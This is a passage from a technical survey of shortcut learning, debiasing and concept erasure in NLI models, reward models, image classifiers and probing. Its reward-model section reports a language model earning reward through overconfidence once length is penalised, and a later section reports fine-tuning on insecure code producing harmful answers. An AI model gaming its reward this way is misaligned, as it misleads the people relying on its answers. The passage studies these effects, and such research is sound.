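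| Dataset | Word imbalance, before → after | Word-pair imbalance, before → after | Largest p-value, ordinary | Largest p-value, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 | $2.2\times10^{-23}$ | $3.2\times10^{-14}$ |
| QNLI (questions and possible answers) | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 | $2.3\times10^{-17}$ | $1.2\times10^{-5}$ |

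On SNLI and QQP, weighting reduced the evidence of bias, but that evidence remained very strong. On QNLI, the fine-tuned models had shown little bias before weighting, and weighting removed the evidence of it. The experiment excluded MultiNLI because the optimiser made its words less balanced, raising the average imbalance from 0.022 to 0.084.

The remaining bias does not depend on pretraining. Serrano and colleagues also trained LSTMs from scratch on the same data, and all of them were biased. On QNLI, the p-value rose from about $10^{-61}$ to $10^{-10}$ with weighting, which is still very strong evidence of bias. On QQP, it fell from about $10^{-638}$ to $10^{-762}$, so the evidence grew stronger, although this is based on one run of each kind.

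Word pairs may be part of the explanation. In a random sample of 200 word pairs per dataset, the weights that made single words less predictive made pairs more predictive, and on SNLI the imbalance roughly doubled. A model could then learn something like the old association with "nobody" from pairs such as "nobody is". Serrano and colleagues measured the pairs in the data but did not test whether the models used them. Their result is evidence that the targeted cues survived, and it suggests how models could switch to word pairs, but it doesn't show that they did.

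The test has two limitations. Its p-values do not measure the size of the accuracy gap, and even a small gap can produce a tiny p-value on a large test set. Examples with an unusual label may also be harder or more often mislabelled, as Serrano and colleagues suggest. The premises in SNLI are photo captions, which rarely establish what someone's favourite thing is, so a non-neutral hypothesis containing "favorite" is likely to be an odd example. Even a model that ignored the word could do worse on such examples. Serrano and colleagues conclude that reweighting existing data may not be enough to remove bias, but they tested only one way of choosing the weights.

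### The reverse of the overlap cue

An inference model can also use overlap in the opposite direction, treating few shared words as a sign that the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tested for this in *Looking at the Overlooked*, using BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI. They sorted all of SNLI by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent for some of the groups.

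| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
| Above 0 and under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 |

The overlap shortcut appears only when every word in the hypothesis is also in the premise. With one or two new words, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rises from 13.3% to 83.0%. The reverse shortcut, which treats low overlap as a sign of non-entailment, appears over a wider range of overlap, and BERT misclassifies almost half of the entailed pairs when overlap is low.

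Some of these misses may come from the difficulty of the examples rather than from a shortcut. Recognizing that "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside" takes some knowledge of what the words mean, while many non-entailed pairs without overlap are easy because the two sentences are about entirely different things. We would expect low accuracy on entailed pairs with low overlap from a model that uses the reverse cue, but also from one that is bad at paraphrase.

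Rajaee and colleagues then tested three debiasing methods. The first trains for 20 epochs instead of three. The second continues training on about 66,000 "forgettable" examples, which a simple word-based model never learned or learned and then forgot. The third uses product of experts, with TinyBERT as the bias-only model. All three improved BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs with full overlap, but the debiased models did about as badly as the ordinary ones on entailed pairs with low overlap.

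This looks like an old shortcut that nobody had tested for, since reliance on low overlap hardly changed. HANS could not have revealed it, because all its pairs have full overlap.

Rajaee and colleagues report accuracy on both halves of HANS, which also helps with a question that Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments left open. The last column below, calculated from the two accuracies, gives the share of all HANS examples that BERT labels as entailment. The correct share is 50%.

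| BERT model | Entailed (%) | Non-entailed (%) | Whole of HANS (%) | Answers "entailment" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5 | 29.3 | 63.9 | 84.6 |
| Longer training | 99.0 | 32.6 | 65.8 | 83.2 |
| Forgettable examples | 91.8 | 55.9 | 73.8 | 68.0 |
| Product of experts | 71.6 | 62.2 | 66.9 | 54.7 |

Product of experts raised accuracy by 32.9 points on the non-entailed half but lowered it by 26.9 on the entailed half, so overall accuracy rose by only 3.0 points. It mainly made BERT less likely to answer "entailment", and only slightly better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair.

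The drop from 98.5% to 71.6% could occur without overcorrection, because a model that simply stopped using overlap would also lose the entailed pairs it had been getting right only because of overlap. If BERT now treated overlap as evidence against entailment, it should answer "entailment" less than half the time on HANS, but it still does so slightly more than half the time. The same model also improved from 56.9% to 71.6% on WANLI, a dataset that people and GPT-3 wrote together to contain fewer such cues. These figures support, at most, overcorrection on some pairs.

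Rajaee and colleagues also found that the overlap shortcut comes from fine-tuning and that BERT learns it very quickly. When they turned inference into a fill-in-the-blank task, BERT without fine-tuning scored 57.5% on the entailed half of HANS and 53.1% on the non-entailed half. After fine-tuning on 32 examples, it scored 98.3% and 3.3%. Balancing the examples by amount of overlap narrowed the gap to 82.2% and 21.5%, though the results varied a lot between runs.

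### Overcorrection and substitution in reward models

Clearer evidence of overcorrection comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training on human preferences. Older reward models tend to give long answers higher scores, and developers have since selected training data to counter this. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, it compared an incorrect answer (184 words on average) with a concise correct answer (171 words) and a wordier version of that correct answer (477 words).

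An older model based on DeBERTa preferred the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer a short incorrect answer to a long correct one. This would look like an improvement on a test that measures only whether a model favours long answers, even though the models still use length.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what happens when a language model trains on a reward with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the reward

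$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}}{100}$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ is 0, 4 or 8. With a penalty, answers became shorter as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. At $\lambda = 0$, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

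Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as substitution, in which the model earns reward through confidence once length is no longer rewarded. But shorter answers also have less room for hedging, so some of the added confidence could come directly from brevity. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish substitution from overcorrection by checking whether other unwanted features change and whether the answers get better or worse. They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish these outcomes from success, because the differences appear only in the answers the model gives after training.

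*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four debiasing techniques on ten language models and measured racial, religious, gender and profession-related stereotypes. Reducing one of these social biases often made others worse or made the models less coherent. The loss of coherence suggests that some of the changes were general damage to the models rather than a switch from one stereotype to another.

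### Images with two shortcuts

The most detailed measurements of two shortcuts in the same model come from computer vision. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a set of composite images for training a classifier to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image has a city or country background and an extra object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of images. They are independent given the type of car, so both match in 90.25% of training images and neither does in 0.25%.

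The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from images distributed like the training set to images where one or both cues mislead. The methods need labels for a cue to correct for it, and Li and colleagues gave them labels for one cue at a time. Subsampling here keeps the same number of images from each combination of car and labelled cue.

| Method | Labelled cue | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
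|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Background* | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Subsampling | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Ordinary training | Object* | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

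*Ordinary training used these labels only to decide when to stop.

Every method reduced the loss from the labelled cue and increased the loss from the other. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Group DRO with labels for both cues reduced the losses to 10.9 points for the background and 3.6 for the object.

A larger drop in accuracy does not always mean that the model relies more on the unlabelled cue. The logistic regression from the earlier example of last-layer retraining shows this if it has two cues, the background and an object, that each match the label 95% of the time. Each cue has a weight of 2.94, and the intended evidence, which is right 80% of the time, has a weight of 1.39. When the object points to the wrong label and the background to the right one, the two cues cancel out and the prediction depends only on the intended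 evidence, so accuracy is 80%. If the weight on the background is then set to zero, the object always outweighs the intended evidence and accuracy falls to 0%, although the weight on the object has not changed.

The UrbanCars figures suggest that something similar happened with that dataset. In the ordinary model, a misleading object lowered accuracy by about 11 points when the background was right, but by about 54 when the background was already wrong. After subsampling by background, the drop was about 36 or 37 points in either case. The average drop across the two cases therefore rose only from about 33 points to 37, much less than the threefold increase in the table. For deep feature reweighting, this average barely changed with either set of labels.

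Subsampling by object caused real switching. A misleading background lowered accuracy by 60 to 65 percentage points, compared with 15 to 58 in the ordinary model, so reliance on the background rose regardless of the object. Group DRO is in between, with average increases of about 6 or 7 points. These averages are rough because they treat every percentage point of accuracy alike, but they are closer to Ravichander and colleagues' measure, which also averages over the other cue.

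When a method infers the cue instead of using labels, the cue it corrects can also depend on training time. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, treats the examples it gets wrong as ones that go against the shortcut, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. On UrbanCars, an ordinary model learns the background first and the object slightly later. When the brief training lasted one epoch, the final model lost 8.1 points from a misleading background and 13.3 from a misleading object. With two epochs, the pattern reversed, and the losses were 23.3 and 5.3. Weak bias-only models for text, such as TinyBERT, could be similarly sensitive to training time if their data contain cues that they learn at different speeds.

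Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that earlier tests had missed. Many training pictures of cartons contain a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to test pictures lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training against texture shortcuts made the model somewhat more likely to treat the watermark as a sign of a carton. Their method trains a separate output layer for each kind of altered image and combines the layers. On UrbanCars it kept all three accuracy losses below 6 points, but it requires researchers to know both cues and be able to alter them.

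### Frozen image features

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) used UrbanCars to test methods that correct the features of a frozen CLIP image encoder. Several of these methods use a language model to list likely shortcuts, then use text descriptions of those shortcuts to find and suppress the corresponding directions in the features. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a linear classifier trained on the features. Each of the last three columns shows the lowest accuracy among groups where that column's cue is misleading.

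| Method | Overall | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 81.2 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 38.7 |
| PRISM, cues named by a language model | 61.5 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 3.2 |
| PRISM, true cues named | 67.9 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 17.7 |
| PRISM-mini, cues named by a language model | 73.8 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 11.3 |
| PRISM-mini, true cues named | 76.6 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 21.0 |

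Naming the true cues helped, but even when the researchers did this, both methods did worse than no debiasing. A language model can predict that trucks often appear in the countryside, but it has no basis for predicting an object that someone pasted into the image.

Mertia and colleagues suggest two explanations for the results. One is that the classifier switched shortcuts. The text directions for the two cues have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so suppressing one may leave part of the other for the classifier to use. The other is that suppressing these directions also destroys information about the cars. The second explanation fits the results better, because switching should improve accuracy on at least one of the cues, and accuracy fell on both, as well as overall.

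Mertia and colleagues' own method needs neither cue labels nor text. It selects pairs of images that show different types of car but are very similar in the frozen features. Of these pairs, 94.8% shared a cue (the background, the kind of object or both), compared with 18.1% of all pairs with different types of car. The method then learns a single linear map that pushes the selected pairs apart and pulls together dissimilar images of the same type. Accuracy when both cues mislead rose from 38.7% to 81.2%. It also rose for each cue separately, so the gain did not come from replacing one shortcut with the other. As with whitening, the features could still contain both cues, and the study did not test whether a probe could detect them.

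## Erasing a feature from the representation directly

Concept erasure edits a model's vectors so that a given type of probe can no longer predict a chosen property from them. Most methods work on a frozen encoder, and some come with a mathematical guarantee, which no debiasing loss has. But the guarantees cover only linear probes, and if the property correlates with the label, erasing it also changes the task information in the vectors.

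### Iterative null-space projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear probe to predict the property, then remove each vector's component along the probe's weights $w$, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with the gender direction in word vectors. Every edited vector $x'$ then has $w\cdot x' = 0$, so the probe gives the same output for every input. The method is named after the probe's null space, the set of vectors for which $w\cdot x = 0$.

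Suppose a vector has only two entries, $(p, m)$. The first is positive if the hypothesis has a negation word and negative if not, and the second is positive if the evidence points to contradiction. A negation probe that uses only the first entry has weights $w=(1,0)$. Projecting out $w$ turns both $(3, 0.5)$ and $(-3, 0.5)$ into $(0, 0.5)$, which removes the information about negation and keeps the evidence about contradiction.

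Real vectors have hundreds of entries, and a new probe can often detect the property along another direction. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train another probe on the edited vectors, project again, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing. Each round removes one dimension for a yes/no property. In the two-entry example, a second round along the remaining direction would reduce every vector to zero.

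After 35 rounds of learning directions from data and removing them from GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Removing learned directions worked better than removing directions chosen by hand, such as "she" minus "he". A linear classifier scored 54.4% after ten learned directions were removed, compared with 80.7% after ten hand-chosen ones were.

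BERT's vectors for biographies needed 300 rounds of projection. The gap between men and women in the share of correct predictions fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy at predicting professions also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%. That many rounds may be unnecessary, because *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) got similar protection against linear classifiers from a single projection based on the groups' means, which disturbed the other relations between words less.

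### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean vector. Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score for the group's mean vector, so every group has the same average score. For a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the average score, so a classifier that always outputs that shared score does at least as well.

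LEACE makes the means equal with the formula

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean and $W$ whitens the vectors. $P$ keeps only the directions in which the whitened vectors vary together with the property, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. This edit moves the vectors less, in mean squared distance, than any other edit of the form $Ax+b$ that gives the guarantee. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while iterative projection removed 360 and a linear classifier still scored above the baseline afterward.

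The two-entry vectors illustrate the guarantee when a cue correlates with the label. Let $p$ be 1 for pairs with negation and −1 for pairs without it, and let $m$ be 1 for contradictions and −1 for other pairs. Both values of each variable are equally common, and $p$ and $m$ agree in 90% of pairs. The formula then sets the first entry to zero and replaces the second with $m - 0.8p$.

| Sentence pair | Share of data (%) | Second entry before | Second entry after |
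|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation | 45 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Contradiction, no negation | 5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Not a contradiction, negation | 5 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Not a contradiction, no negation | 45 | −1 | −0.2 |

The average after the edit is zero both with and without negation, so logistic regression would learn nothing about negation from these vectors. But all four values differ, so a nonlinear probe could identify negation perfectly. LEACE has moved the cue into the entry that holds the task evidence.

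A simple cut-off at zero would still predict negation with 90% accuracy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about convex losses rather than the accuracy of every possible cut-off. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score can rank the groups differently even when their means are equal.

The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Among contradictions alone, the values are 0.2 with negation and 1.8 without, so a linear probe can easily separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues warned about this in their work on biographies, where a probe might fail to predict gender overall but succeed among nurses.

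### Later classifiers, later layers and nonlinear probes

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from frozen BERT vectors of biographies. The gender gap in correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about 65% of the improvement. This happened even though the method's guarantee covered the vectors that the new classifier used, probably because the gap is measured between men and women within each profession, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

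Whether a classifier's predictions leak an erased property may also depend on how many labels it has. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe vectors in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. If the women are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and the men at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, both means are $(0,0)$, so the vectors meet LEACE's condition. But a linear classifier with four labels can give each cluster its own label, so the predicted label reveals the person's gender. Ravfogel et al. prove that predictions with two labels can't leak the property in this way, under a condition based on classifiers that output only two possible probabilities. The vectors in the table above fail that condition, because a cut-off predicts negation so well.

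Later layers of a network can undo linear erasure because they are nonlinear. With the four clusters, a layer that multiplied the two entries would output 1 for women and −1 for men, which a linear probe could read. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase the property at every layer in order, fitting each edit to hidden states changed by the earlier edits. They leave open whether a model trained under such edits would learn to encode the property nonlinearly. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that LEACE can leave the background in Waterbirds images readable by a quadratic probe, which uses products of entries.

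Nonlinear probes are harder to block than linear ones. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear probe without damaging the vectors, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. Newer methods still do well against the probes researchers have tried. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects vectors onto fewer dimensions and brings nonlinear probes close to chance in some configurations. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three types of nonlinear probe predicted gender from edited biography vectors with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the majority. Accuracy at predicting profession was 73% to 75%. These results are good evidence that the edits block the probes tested, but they don't guarantee that other probes would fail.

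### Why a probe for the cue also uses the task

Iterative projection relies on its probe to find the cue and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can fail even when the cue and the task occupy separate entries of the representation and the cue can be predicted perfectly from its own entries alone.

The proof concerns the margin, the distance from a classifier's boundary to the nearest example. In a four-vector example, the vectors $(p, m)$ are $(1,2)$ and $(3,-2)$ with negation, and $(-1,-2)$ and $(-3,2)$ without it. Probes with $w=(1,0)$ and $w=(2,1)$ both classify all four correctly, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of about 1.79. Maximizing the margin therefore gives the second probe, even though using the task entry $m$ does not improve accuracy.

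Tilting the probe works because the task entry has the same sign as negation at the two vectors nearest the original boundary. The correlation needs to hold only at such points, so its failure at $(3,-2)$ doesn't matter. The result also applies to logistic regression, which approaches the maximum-margin solution on separable data if trained long enough.

Projecting out $w=(2,1)$ mixes the two entries, and the second becomes $0.8m - 0.4p$. Suppose two hypotheses have the same weak evidence of contradiction, $m=0.5$, but one contains negation ($p=3$) and the other doesn't ($p=-3$). Their second entries become $-0.8$ and $1.6$. A classifier that predicts contradiction whenever this entry is positive ignored negation before the edit. Now negation lowers the entry, so the classifier uses it as evidence against contradiction and predicts contradiction only for the hypothesis without it. Another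 round of projection could remove the one remaining direction, along with all the evidence about the task.

### Projection and adversarial removal on MultiNLI

Kumar and colleagues tested this on MultiNLI, with the labels reduced to contradiction or not contradiction. They trained RoBERTa only on pairs without negation words, so the classifier could not learn the shortcut. They then froze the model and applied iterative projection, using datasets that varied in how often negation and contradiction agreed, from 50% of pairs (no correlation) upwards. Ideally, projection would not change this classifier's accuracy.

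Accuracy held up only when there was no correlation. At every other level of correlation, it eventually fell to 50%, the same as random guessing. Retraining the output layer after each round reduced the loss, but accuracy still dropped by more than 20 points when agreement was above 80%. The first negation probe's accuracy roughly matched the level of agreement, as expected if it was detecting contradiction instead of negation.

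Weak probes may partly explain the collapse. Kumar and colleagues trained each probe for one pass over at most 8,000 pairs, at a very low learning rate. When there was no correlation, the probe scored about 50%, which they take to mean that the encoder did not represent negation at all. That seems unlikely, because Izmailov and colleagues could detect negation even in pretrained BERT. A better-trained probe might have detected negation more accurately and relied less on task features.

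Stopping the projections early doesn't necessarily help. In a synthetic task, the model had to detect number words, and sentence length was the cue. When the cue agreed with the label 80% of the time, accuracy first dropped at about the sixth or seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the projections began.

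To assess adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues use a spuriousness score. They compare a classifier's accuracy on examples where the cue points to the wrong label with the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples:

$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the classifier}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier}}\right|$$

If the clean classifier is 80% accurate and the other is 60% accurate, the score is 0.25. On MultiNLI, adversarial training gave a lower score than ordinary training at every level of correlation, but the score stayed well above zero. The adversary's accuracy stopped falling at about the level of agreement. A representation that held only the task evidence would give the same accuracy, so the adversary's accuracy can't be used to tell success from partial failure.

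Kumar and colleagues also began adversarial training from a clean MultiNLI classifier and saw its spuriousness score rise. They attribute the rise to the method, but the correlated training data could have caused it, since ordinary training on such data produced even higher scores. Their synthetic task gives better evidence against the method, because with noisy labels, ordinary training kept the score at zero and adversarial training raised it.

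### Silencing a feature in a toy autoencoder

Erasure can also fail because two features share a direction. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) study this in a toy model with synthetic inputs, not a language model. The model is a small autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input has 16 features, each usually absent, and the encoder compresses them into four numbers, so features have to share directions.

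In the main setup, features A and B point in exactly opposite directions. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be their strengths and $e$ be B's direction. Together they add $(x_B - x_A)\,e$ to the hidden vector. A linear edit that sends $e$ to zero also sends $-e$ to zero, so it can't remove B and keep A. In this setup, LEACE made B undetectable from its output, but the model's error in reconstructing A roughly doubled.

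If the directions for A and B are close but not on the same line, a linear edit can remove B and keep A unchanged, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions. This minimum is 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. The edit also amplifies small errors along the stretched directions.

Samanta and colleagues then trained the model to stop reporting B, without erasing it. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher score than a random input without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Training with the encoder fixed lowered the AUROC of B's output to 0.505. Restoring that output's bias, a single number, to its earlier value raised the AUROC to 0.815.

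This worked because the output unit adds a bias to its score and replaces negative results with zero. The information about B was still in the score, but below the cut-off. For example, suppose the score is 0.6 for an input with B and 0.2 for one without. A bias of −1 turns both into zero, whereas a bias of −0.3 gives 0.3 and 0. Recovery was only partial. With about 1% false alarms, the repaired output detected 35.5% of the inputs with B. The repair also requires a saved copy of the old bias.

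When the encoder could change too, the same repair gave an AUROC of only 0.501. A linear probe's score on the hidden vector fell from 0.867 to 0.511, so it could barely detect the feature, but a more flexible decision-tree probe still reached 0.722, down from 0.931. Adding a little noise to the hidden vectors reduced this score to 0.502, so the remaining trace was fragile.

The pressure to weaken B came mostly from the other outputs. B was independent of the other features, so representing it in the shared space only interfered with reconstructing them. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, B's encoder vector shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B absent from every input, the length did not change. Negation and word overlap differ from B because they correlate with the label and the task requires them, so training may put much less pressure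 on a language model's encoder to discard them.

### Blocking new reliance during fine-tuning

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that researchers should remove the correlation and not the feature, since a pretrained model may use the feature for good reasons. Their method, GRASP, keeps what the model already represents and tries to stop fine-tuning from adding new reliance on it:

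1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with LoRA, which learns a small update $\Delta W$ for each of many weight matrices.
2. For each matrix, find the strongest direction of the update. This is a pair of unit vectors, $v$ on the input side and $u$ on the output side.
3. Discard the update and fine-tune again from the pretrained model, removing that direction from every gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u^\top g\,v)\,uv^\top$$

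The quantity $u^\top W v$ then stays close to its pretrained value. GRASP needs no labels for the unwanted feature. It assumes that this feature pushes the weights in the same direction in every training example, while a varied task spreads its updates over many directions, so the strongest direction should correspond to the unwanted feature.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, and their set of right-leaning financial posts from Reddit. Fine-tuning on either of the first two can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and fine-tuning on the Reddit posts shifted a model's answers about politics. The harmful answers in the table exclude incoherent ones. The task scores are the percentage of insecure code, adherence to the style of the medical data (0 to 5), and the substance of financial advice (0 to 5).

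| Training data | Unwanted effect | Effect: ordinary | Effect: GRASP | Task: ordinary | Task: GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32B model | Harmful answers (%) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Bad medical advice, 1.5B model | Harmful answers (%) | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Financial posts, 1.5B model | Probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The code result is the strongest, with no harmful answers and almost no loss on the task. The medical result is based on a drop from about 20 harmful answers to about 4, out of at most 800. On the financial posts, GRASP removed a little over half of the political shift, measured against the pretrained model's probability of 0.336. But the resulting model's advice was still much less substantial than the pretrained model's, which scored 1.69.

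Blocking one direction per matrix leaves others through which a model could learn the same thing. This happened when Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took the direction from labelled examples of harmful answers instead of using GRASP's directions. After one pass through the insecure code, 0.6% of the model's answers were harmful, rising to 3.3% after two. With GRASP's directions, the share stayed at zero through three passes.

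All three tests measure the model's answers, so they don't show whether the unwanted feature became harder to read from its hidden states. GRASP may also be a poor fit for inference cues. Choosing between three labels is a much narrower task than writing code or giving financial advice, so the strongest direction of the update could easily represent the task itself.

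## What it takes to show that a model no longer relies on a cue

A model can encode a cue without using it, which is the main objection to treating probing results as evidence of reliance. A test of reliance has to change either the cue in the input or the vectors inside the model and measure whether the predictions change.

### Properties that models encode without needing them

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained inference models on data in which a chosen property never varied. For tense, they kept only the MultiNLI pairs in which both sentences had a past-tense main verb, which left 69,652 training pairs. Tense therefore couldn't help a model tell entailment from contradiction. They built similar sets with only singular subjects or only singular objects, and trained comparison models on ordinary samples of the same size. Then they froze the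 encoders and trained probes on sentences in which the property did vary.

In an LSTM model that averages its vectors over the words, a probe detected tense about equally well after ordinary training (82.9% accuracy) and after training on past-tense pairs alone (82.8%). Guessing would score 50%. The results were also close for detecting whether the subject was singular or plural (79.5% and 78.8%) and whether the object was singular or plural (76.1% and 75.5%).

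Much of this information came from the pretrained GloVe word vectors. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training. In a synthetic task, the label depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. The models still encoded whether a string contained the letter "c", which the researchers had inserted at random, and this was easier to read from larger vectors.

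The parsing rules that selected the pairs agreed with the standard tense labels only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. The experiment also shows only that the models didn't need tense, but they may still have responded to it. If tense never varies in training, nothing pushes the output layer's weight on it to zero, so a present-tense sentence could shift the prediction.

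### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a given property to predict words. They erased the property from BERT's final vectors with iterative null-space projection and measured how much worse its predictions became. Any large edit does some damage, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. If the random edit does as much harm as the erasure, there is no evidence that BERT uses the property.

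The table gives results for ordinary text, in which BERT can see the word it has to predict. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any edit. Its vectors have 768 dimensions.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
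| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Erasing part of speech had the clearest effect, doing far more damage than the random edit. Phrase boundaries were easy to read from the vectors, but erasing them did no harm. Probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of erasure, though six properties are too few to establish much.

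The evidence on grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. Erasing them removed nearly the whole vector, and random removal did almost as much damage. When BERT had to predict hidden words, accuracy was 4.67% after either edit. Phrase boundaries also mattered slightly in that setting. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while the random edit lowered it to 57.3%.

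One objection to amnesic probing is that its results can mislead if the erasure removes too little or too much. It may remove too little because the projection blocks only linear probes. After the researchers erased broad part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, so the later layers had recovered most of the information. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe for a cue can also pick up task features that correlate with it, so the erasure may remove those features too. Word prediction would then get worse even if BERT never used the cue.

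The random control can't detect this second error, because random directions have no special connection to the task. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a control in which they gave the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations. There it reached only 73.8%, a sign that the erasure had removed other information too. They caution that what they remove only approximates the property. The problem is worse for word overlap in inference, because overlap correlates strongly with entailment.

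### What a probe's score measures

A probe may not measure the property it is named after, regardless of whether the model uses that property. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why accuracy can't rule this out. To apply this argument to overlap, suppose a probe adds 1 to a pair's score if the pair has full overlap and 0.5 if the premise entails the hypothesis. Every overlapping pair then scores at least 1 and every other pair at most 0.5, so the probe detects overlap perfectly. But its score also changes when only entailment changes.

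Klein measured such unwanted sensitivity in probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one task, the probes were trained to tell surgeons from nurses on biographies in which gender matched the stereotype 90% of the time. On Qwen, 65 of 70 probes were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one. When Klein had a language model change only the gender words in test biographies, the probes' scores moved by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses, depending on the probe.

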